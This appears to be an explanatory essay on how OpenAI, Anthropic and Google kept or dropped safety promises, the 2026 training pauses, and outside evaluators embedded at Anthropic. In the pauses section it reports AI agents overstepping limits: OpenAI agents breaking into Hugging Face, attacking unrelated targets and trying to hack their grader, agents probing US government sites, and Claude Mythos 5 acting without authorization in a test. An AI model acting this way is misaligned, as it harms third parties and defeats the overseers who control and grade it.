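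According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025. The company published two more versions of the old policy that spring, and in May it still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. This was not necessarily deceptive, since the change was only a proposal and the board approved it much later. But people who joined or defended Anthropic in 2025 because of the promise did not know that the person leading work on the policy was trying to remove the promise.

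Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agrees that the promise played some part in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation, because the company had hoped that governments would turn its promises into law.

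Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He also gives it credit for being open about this before it had to be, rather than quietly changing the policy just before releasing a dangerous model. Neither he nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it. Both think a company should answer for having made a promise even when it is right to abandon it.

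On balance, readers were misled about how binding the promise was, though there is no good evidence that anyone at Anthropic set out to mislead them. Both men now object to the company's use of "committed" to describe its new policy and would prefer "intending". Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost to itself.

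## Safety promises with dates, shares and triggers at OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's promise to pause depended on how capable its models became. OpenAI and Google have tied safety promises to such things as a date, a share of computing power, another project's chance of success and how careful their rivals are. Google also made a promise that depended on none of these, and withdrew it less than seven years later.

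### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI forecast that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within the decade. It aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence in four years, by July 2027, and committed to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem.

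The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale to do much of the remaining work. To check that the system was safe, they would search automatically for bad behaviour, use other AI models to help judge its answers, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them.

OpenAI warned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". But it set a fairly demanding test of success, since a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

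OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI also didn't explain how it would spread the computing over the four years. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a source familiar with the team said its members were never told whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

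Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing in the first year and doubled this every year, for a total of 1,500 over four years. The three readings would then give the following amounts:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the original amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3 percent |
| 5 percent of the original amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3 percent |
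| 2 percent for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.3 percent |

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI's quarterly budgets never gave it anything close to 20 percent, and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short from the beginning.

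OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. It could have argued that, on the third reading of its promise, the team was not due much computing until July 2026. It could also have argued that work done elsewhere in the company counted, because it had promised the computing to the problem as a whole and had written that it expected many teams to contribute.

Neither argument is very convincing. OpenAI's announcement first mentions the pledge alongside the new team, and few readers would have guessed that most of the computing might arrive in the last year. The sources were anonymous, and some may have been bitter about losing an internal fight over resources, but their accounts broadly agree with what Leike said publicly. OpenAI could have answered them with a single number. The company very probably broke the promise as most people understood it, though the wording was too vague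 to prove a breach.

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week in May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its broader research. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over the alignment research and left for Anthropic that August.

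A failed forecast doesn't explain this well. OpenAI did not announce that superintelligence was further away, or easier to make safe, than it had thought. Altman and Greg Brockman, replying to Leike, emphasized testing models under development over theoretical ways to make future models safe. That was a reason to change the team's research, but hardly to deny it computing power. Kahn's sources thought that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing, and that the team was in trouble once he lost that influence. OpenAI may also have underestimated how much computing its products would need, but it has not offered that explanation.

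OpenAI has kept part of the original plan. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after Superalignment's deadline. But this target covers AI research in general, so a system could meet it without contributing to safety.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had begun by August 2026 to require a new kind of monitoring when it used reinforcement learning to train its most capable models. This added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost, a figure unrelated to the 20 percent in the 2023 pledge. The monitoring rule is much easier to check from inside the company than the pledge, because the monitor is either running on a given model or not.

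### A better-than-even chance

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI made this promise, usually called the stop-and-assist clause, because it worried that the last stage of building AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

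OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is only an example, so OpenAI could choose a different trigger in a given case.

The Charter does not name anyone to estimate the chance. OpenAI would presumably do it, and would also decide whether the other project was careful and shared its values. It knows much less about a rival's unreleased models than about its own, and it would be deciding whether to give up the business its investors have funded. An outside group with access to several companies' models could make a better estimate, but OpenAI has not promised to ask one or accept its answer.

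It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI first or building it at all. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are equally close, and there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them will build AGI within two years. If success means being first, each has a 25 percent chance, so neither rival meets the condition. If it means building AGI at all, each might have a 60 percent chance, because the companies tend to advance together. Both rivals would then meet the condition, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help.

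If success means being first, the clause is least likely to apply in a close race, which is what it was meant to prevent.

If success means building AGI at all, the condition may well have been met by the end of 2026. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028. Not For Private Gain quotes Altman as saying in January 2025 that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. If he still believes this in January 2027, he will think it more likely than not that someone will build AGI within two years.

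He may expect that someone to be OpenAI. A company that believes it is in the lead never has to apply the clause, and none of these forecasts gives a particular rival's chances. It is hard to see how anyone could ever show that OpenAI has broken this promise, and the available evidence does not show it.

The clause survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and was still on its website in June 2026. But in April 2026 Altman published five new principles for the company, which do not include a promise to stop competing. The closest passage in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. OpenAI could collaborate without giving up its own project, and the passage sets no probability that would require it to collaborate.

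In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones. OpenAI also presents the Charter as the principles it uses to pursue its mission. Altman promised in April to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't say in that post whether the new principles replace the old promise.

OpenAI has started to cooperate with its rivals while still competing with them. In September 2026 it revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Dario Amodei had just asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement to stop competing with a rival and assist it would go much further than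 sharing safety work, so OpenAI might need government permission to keep its promise, a problem the Charter doesn't mention.

### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI introduced its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and issued a second version in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

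The first half of this contrast overstates the change. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if it first made the model safe enough. Under the new version, OpenAI rates a model's abilities as "High" or "Critical" and then decides separately whether the safeguards are adequate. The exception for rivals was a more important change.

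According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also meet three conditions:

- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
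- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

The last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's old escape clause, which did not require Anthropic to stay more careful than its competitor. But it is easy to meet if the competitor has hardly any safeguards. For example, if OpenAI normally blocks 95 percent of attempts to misuse a model and the rival blocks 20 percent, OpenAI could drop to 30 percent and still meet this condition. The condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself assesses, might prevent such a large cut, but it also becomes easier to meet when the rival is more reckless, because attackers can already use the rival's model.

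The trigger is also slightly unclear. Under the framework, another company need only "develop or release" such a system, but the summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only a release. It would be hard to rigorously confirm what safeguards another company has on an unreleased model.

The framework also takes rivals' conduct into account in a second, less noticed provision. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies. This is part of the ordinary procedure, and the conditions listed above do not apply to it. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of its rivals' releases and not announce an adjustment.

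In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it said it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two developments as background to its new safeguards: an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and an upcoming model called Astra appeared to be close to the Critical level for cyberattacks.

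On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so. It still linked to the April 2025 framework as the one in force. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave some early guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". So the model seems to have arrived before the update to the framework.

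This mattered because in 2025 OpenAI had not specified any safeguards for the Critical level, and had instead promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it did. The plan relied on OpenAI predicting when its own models would approach the threshold, early enough to finish the rules. OpenAI was also wrong about the Hugging Face model. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki said the company wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

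There is also some doubt about who was running the framework at the time. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high without further safeguards. There is no exception for careless rivals. The framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

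The older framework remains in force alongside the newer document. If OpenAI used the older framework's exception for rivals, it would still have to satisfy the newer document, so the exception may give it less freedom than it did in 2025. However, the newer document also lets OpenAI decide what level of risk is acceptable and consider other companies' models when doing so.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. If every company had to follow the same rules, none would need an exception in case its rivals were careless.

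### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. None of these plans depended on what its rivals did.

In the second version of its safety framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless every company with similar models adopts them. It described these as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. In the third version, published in September 2025, it added thresholds for new dangers, such as AI that is very good at manipulating people,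 and kept the view that some safeguards need the whole field to take part.

Google's exception is much broader than OpenAI's. To use its exception, OpenAI has to confirm that a particular rival has been careless, announce that it is changing its requirements, and stay more careful than that rival. Google set itself no such conditions and could point to a general lack of similar protocols across the field, a lack that already existed when it wrote the exception.

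Google was at least candid about how little it was promising. Readers of the second version could see that they shouldn't count on the company to protect its models if other companies didn't do the same. Anthropic took a similar position a year later, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but by then many people had relied on its earlier promise.

Google's change is hard to attribute to a failed forecast. It came nine months after the first version, and Google's argument that safeguards work better when everyone has them would have been just as good in May 2024. The company may have hoped then that its rivals would move faster, but it didn't write this down.

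### A promise with no forecast

In June 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and the company had decided not to renew the contract. The pledge still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

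Google did not tie the pledge to a date, a capability or the conduct of other companies, but it said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

Google removed the pledge on February 4, 2025, the same day that Google DeepMind published the second version of its safety framework. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI as geopolitics grew more complex, and that democracies should lead. They thought companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They also wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Google replaced the list of banned uses with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law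 and human rights.

Hassabis and Manyika did not say that Google had expected anything different in 2018. There is also little reason to assume that Google had forecast international competition in AI mild enough for it to stay out of weapons. The Chinese government had announced in July 2017, almost a year before Google made the pledge, that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Google also knew that the Pentagon wanted its AI, since a Pentagon contract had caused the protest.

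The point about general-purpose technology does not explain why Google removed the pledge either. The pledge covered technology whose main purpose was to injure people, so Google could have sold a general-purpose model to almost anyone without breaking it.

Changes in the market and in politics explain more. OpenAI had removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and both Anthropic and Meta had made their models available for American defence work that November. Google had won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022 and had good reason to want more. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also led many people to reconsider whether it was wrong to help democracies arm themselves. Some of Google's leaders may sincerely have changed their minds about what was right, which would not have required any forecast to fail.

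In July 2018, Hassabis had also signed a pledge organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The signers promised not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without human control. Hassabis made that promise in his own name, so Google's new principles do not cancel it.

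## Slowing down when progress outruns the plan

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. By the end of November, it had still stopped some of its training for several weeks and postponed work on its next model. OpenAI had also announced two pauses by then. Both companies' models were improving faster than their safeguards.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause came after several of its models broke into Hugging Face during testing. On July 20, after finding that AI agents had compromised its own research systems, the company shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with more restrictions. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, when OpenAI wrote that meeting its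 new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, because its safety framework required this. The written rule did slow the company down, though perhaps less than its wording suggested. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt development of a model at the Critical level, but it let some Astra training continue in more secure environments and kept many other jobs paused. In its defense, OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had reached that level.

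OpenAI also reported that in the week after August 7, the reinforcement learning work it analysed used 59.2 percent less computing power for Astra-class models and 17.2 percent more for other models. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

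The July shutdown had a much larger effect. OpenAI reports a "sharp decline" in the computing it used for reinforcement learning, because the shutdown affected a service that many kinds of training relied on. In August it restricted one class of model, and researchers used the processors for other models. The figures don't prove that research continued at nearly full speed, because they cover only one week and researchers may have learned less from the other models than they would have from Astra.

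In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

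### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the start of September, saying it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic found that the model had started out believing it was in a simulation and kept believing this despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company has since built a tool that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

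Later that month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry had to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. A group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei thought equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident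 had happened to it.

Amodei had been predicting fast progress for years, so it can't have surprised him much. His failed forecast seems to have been about safety. He had thought a company could manage the risks by investing enough in preventing them, and he now thought prevention also needed more time to catch up.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
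2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

The only step Anthropic could take alone does not slow anything down by itself. The other steps had some support. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for an industry slowdown, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). But later in September President Trump said the United States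 would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president to share information on the dangers of AI. The companies also had to decide what to agree to. In October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how difficult pacing is.

### Why not in 2023

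Some people called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" then because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, or deceive or cheat much. He compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

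This is a good argument about experiments on misaligned models, but there were other ways to use the time. Amodei writes in the same essay that a slowdown would give society more time for public deliberation, which was just as true in 2023. Protecting a model from theft also takes years of preparation, and much of this work doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Anthropic later delayed a model partly because its security needed more work.

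Anthropic's first promise to pause also dates from 2023. This is consistent with Amodei's view, because the promise was about future, more dangerous models. But the company withdrew it only a few months before the acceleration that persuaded him slowing down had become worthwhile.

### The six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if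 necessary.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

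The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay.

The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, and in January they can use what they have learned. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, six weeks would make them 13 to 14 percent more efficient. The same computing power would then produce a somewhat better model in January than in November. The processors reserved for the run can also do other work in the meantime, as OpenAI's did in August.

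Anthropic does lose the new model's help with research for about six weeks. The 14-day wait targets this kind of help and applies to every new frontier model, so Lifland expects it to achieve more than the longer delay if Anthropic keeps to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research. His median estimates are that the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

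Amodei has proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

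All these estimates are uncertain. They come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, which had recently underestimated how much AI was speeding up research, and Lifland thinks it also slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. But even five times the estimated effect would be only about two weeks.

### What the delay might still achieve

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, six weeks is nearly half of it. Amodei is considering the delay's effect on Anthropic's competitive position, while Lifland is considering its effect on when dangerous AI arrives, so they can both be right.

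A better reply to Lifland's estimate is that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it trained the model. If it would otherwise have built a powerful model that foreign spies could easily steal, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days. The delay's value depends on how much Anthropic improves its security by January, which outsiders will find hard to judge unless they know what standard the company was trying to meet.

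The staff transfers may also matter more than the delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley argues that the delay is only one of several costly steps Anthropic has taken at once. If the 100 employees stay in their new jobs after January, they could keep improving safety long after the run has started, and fewer people would be working on capabilities.

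### A rule or a choice

The November delay differs from the promise Anthropic dropped in February in nearly every respect except that both concern slowing down.

| | Promise to pause, as published in 2023 | Delay of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to slow down | Anthropic can build a more dangerous model than it can safeguard under its published rules | Anthropic decides that it wants a higher standard of security and alignment |
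| What stops | Training or release of new models | Pretraining of one model |
| How long | Until the required safeguards are in place | At least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic thinks it necessary |
| How Anthropic could avoid it | Change the policy, or loosen it in an extreme emergency after consulting governments | Decide not to delay |

Discretion may have worked better than the rule. Anthropic went 29 months without pausing under its promise, then slowed its training twice in the nine months after dropping it. Karnofsky had argued that the prospect of a ruinous pause pressured staff to find that models were safe. A company that can choose a six-week delay has less reason to deceive itself about safety. The summer's pause also followed incidents that a rule based on capability thresholds might have missed.

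Anthropic had used its discretion this way before, when it had no published safety framework. In the 2025 conversation that the Council on Foreign Relations published, Amodei said the company had delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. That delay was about four times as long as the minimum Anthropic set in November 2026, although it applied to a release rather than to training.

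But comparing Anthropic's conduct before and after February proves little, because the incidents and the acceleration also came in 2026. The company might also have paused under the old policy, possibly for much longer, once it determined in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is also evidence that a company can slow down while it has a written rule.

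The other interpretation is that Anthropic chose the timing, length and terms to suit itself. One commenter on LessWrong wondered whether it had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a deception. The essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, which sceptics may find suspicious, though many new shareholders would presumably be unhappy to learn that the next product will be late.

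OpenAI faced similar doubts in August. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some people online suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and pointed out that outsiders could hardly tell the difference. Altman had said that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. Some investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. Their disappointment gave the company reason both to avoid a real pause and to find a respectable explanation for any delay.

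In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that pacing needed to be "predictable" and "verifiable".

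Internal schedules from before the decision would help show which of the two readings is right. The delay was a real sacrifice if Anthropic had its data and processors ready for a run in November, but it gave up almost nothing if it had always planned to start in January. The evaluators now working inside the company may be able to check this. Records of how Anthropic used the processors during the delay, like those OpenAI published for August, would show how much other work it did in place of the run.

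Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend the delay. If its security work is unfinished and it extends the delay while a rival overtakes it, that would be strong evidence that its discretion can withstand commercial pressure. Starting on time with the work unfinished would suggest that the company had chosen a delay short enough to do it little commercial harm.

The most useful evidence would be a list of the times employees proposed slowing down and their managers refused. Outsiders usually hear only about the delays a company chooses to make, which makes its discretion look better than it may be. If the company has published a rule for when it will pause, they can at least notice when it should have paused but didn't.

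## Who can hold an AI organization to its word

Outsiders who notice that a company has broken its own rule may still be unable to do anything about it. Political scientists define accountability more strictly than the public often does, and their definition is more useful for judging promises. In the looser sense, a company is accountable if it publishes a lot and seems to mean well.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as informal as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, a public audit office usually exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure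 on the minister.

For Bovens, an actor is accountable only if it feels obliged to answer and could face consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them. Transparency alone is therefore not enough, because an AI company can publish hundreds of pages about safety without owing anyone an explanation.

### Scores from public documents

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, taken word for word from the original text. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents showed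 it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little evidence, not that they found the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. A company that sensibly keeps quiet about how it protects its models gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the commitment on model weights hardly suited companies that mostly don't develop models.

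High scores have the same weakness, because companies "control their scores by deciding what information to publish", as Wang and colleagues write. Public documents also can't show whether a company would have done the same things without making a promise. And a good score covers only the promises on the list. OpenAI came first in a study of the period when it disbanded its Superalignment team, after very probably breaking its pledge to give that team computing power. The study didn't count that pledge because it was not one of the White House commitments.

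The promise that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and anyone could see whether they had. Ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve frameworks. xAI published only a draft by the deadline, promised a revised version within three months and took about six.

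A poor framework requires little of the company that publishes it. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents kill people, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52 percent. A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because the criteria are stricter than much of what the companies had signed.

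Researchers can judge AI companies from public documents, but the companies don't have to answer their questions, and a bad score does little more than embarrass a company.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An evaluator who works inside a company can ask much better questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this by citing the Hugging Face incident, which happened too early in development for tests on a finished model to catch. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can test those by questioning the model.

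Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), they have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. It withholds customers' data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models, because the evaluators may also work with its competitors.

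METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and has the final say on what belongs in them. In return, METR may say publicly what access it had and whether it thought the removals were reasonable.

METR used this right in its November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report included a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not because of Anthropic's redactions. Readers still couldn't check the conclusion, but they knew how much they were taking on trust.

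METR has also criticized its host. In a review published on October 20, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It did not credit Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. METR wrote the review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication, but 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic removed nothing.

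So the evaluators can question and judge, but they can't impose consequences, and Anthropic doesn't have to keep them beyond whatever their contract requires. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The new terms, which Anthropic published a month later, address the worry about a veto but not the worry that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority.

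Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions. The company bases its approach on the bank examiners who work full time inside large banks. But a bank examiner represents an authority that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank can't remove the examiner. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary access is not enough, since he included embedded evaluators among the five principles he proposed for legislation in November.

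Independence is another problem. Gyges points out that METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for these assessments, but Anthropic does pay Accenture, the consulting company that became its first embedded evaluator in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so Accenture could afford to lose the contract, though the managers responsible for it might not see it that way.

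Anthropic agrees that the money should come from governments or a pooled fund, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet. It has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

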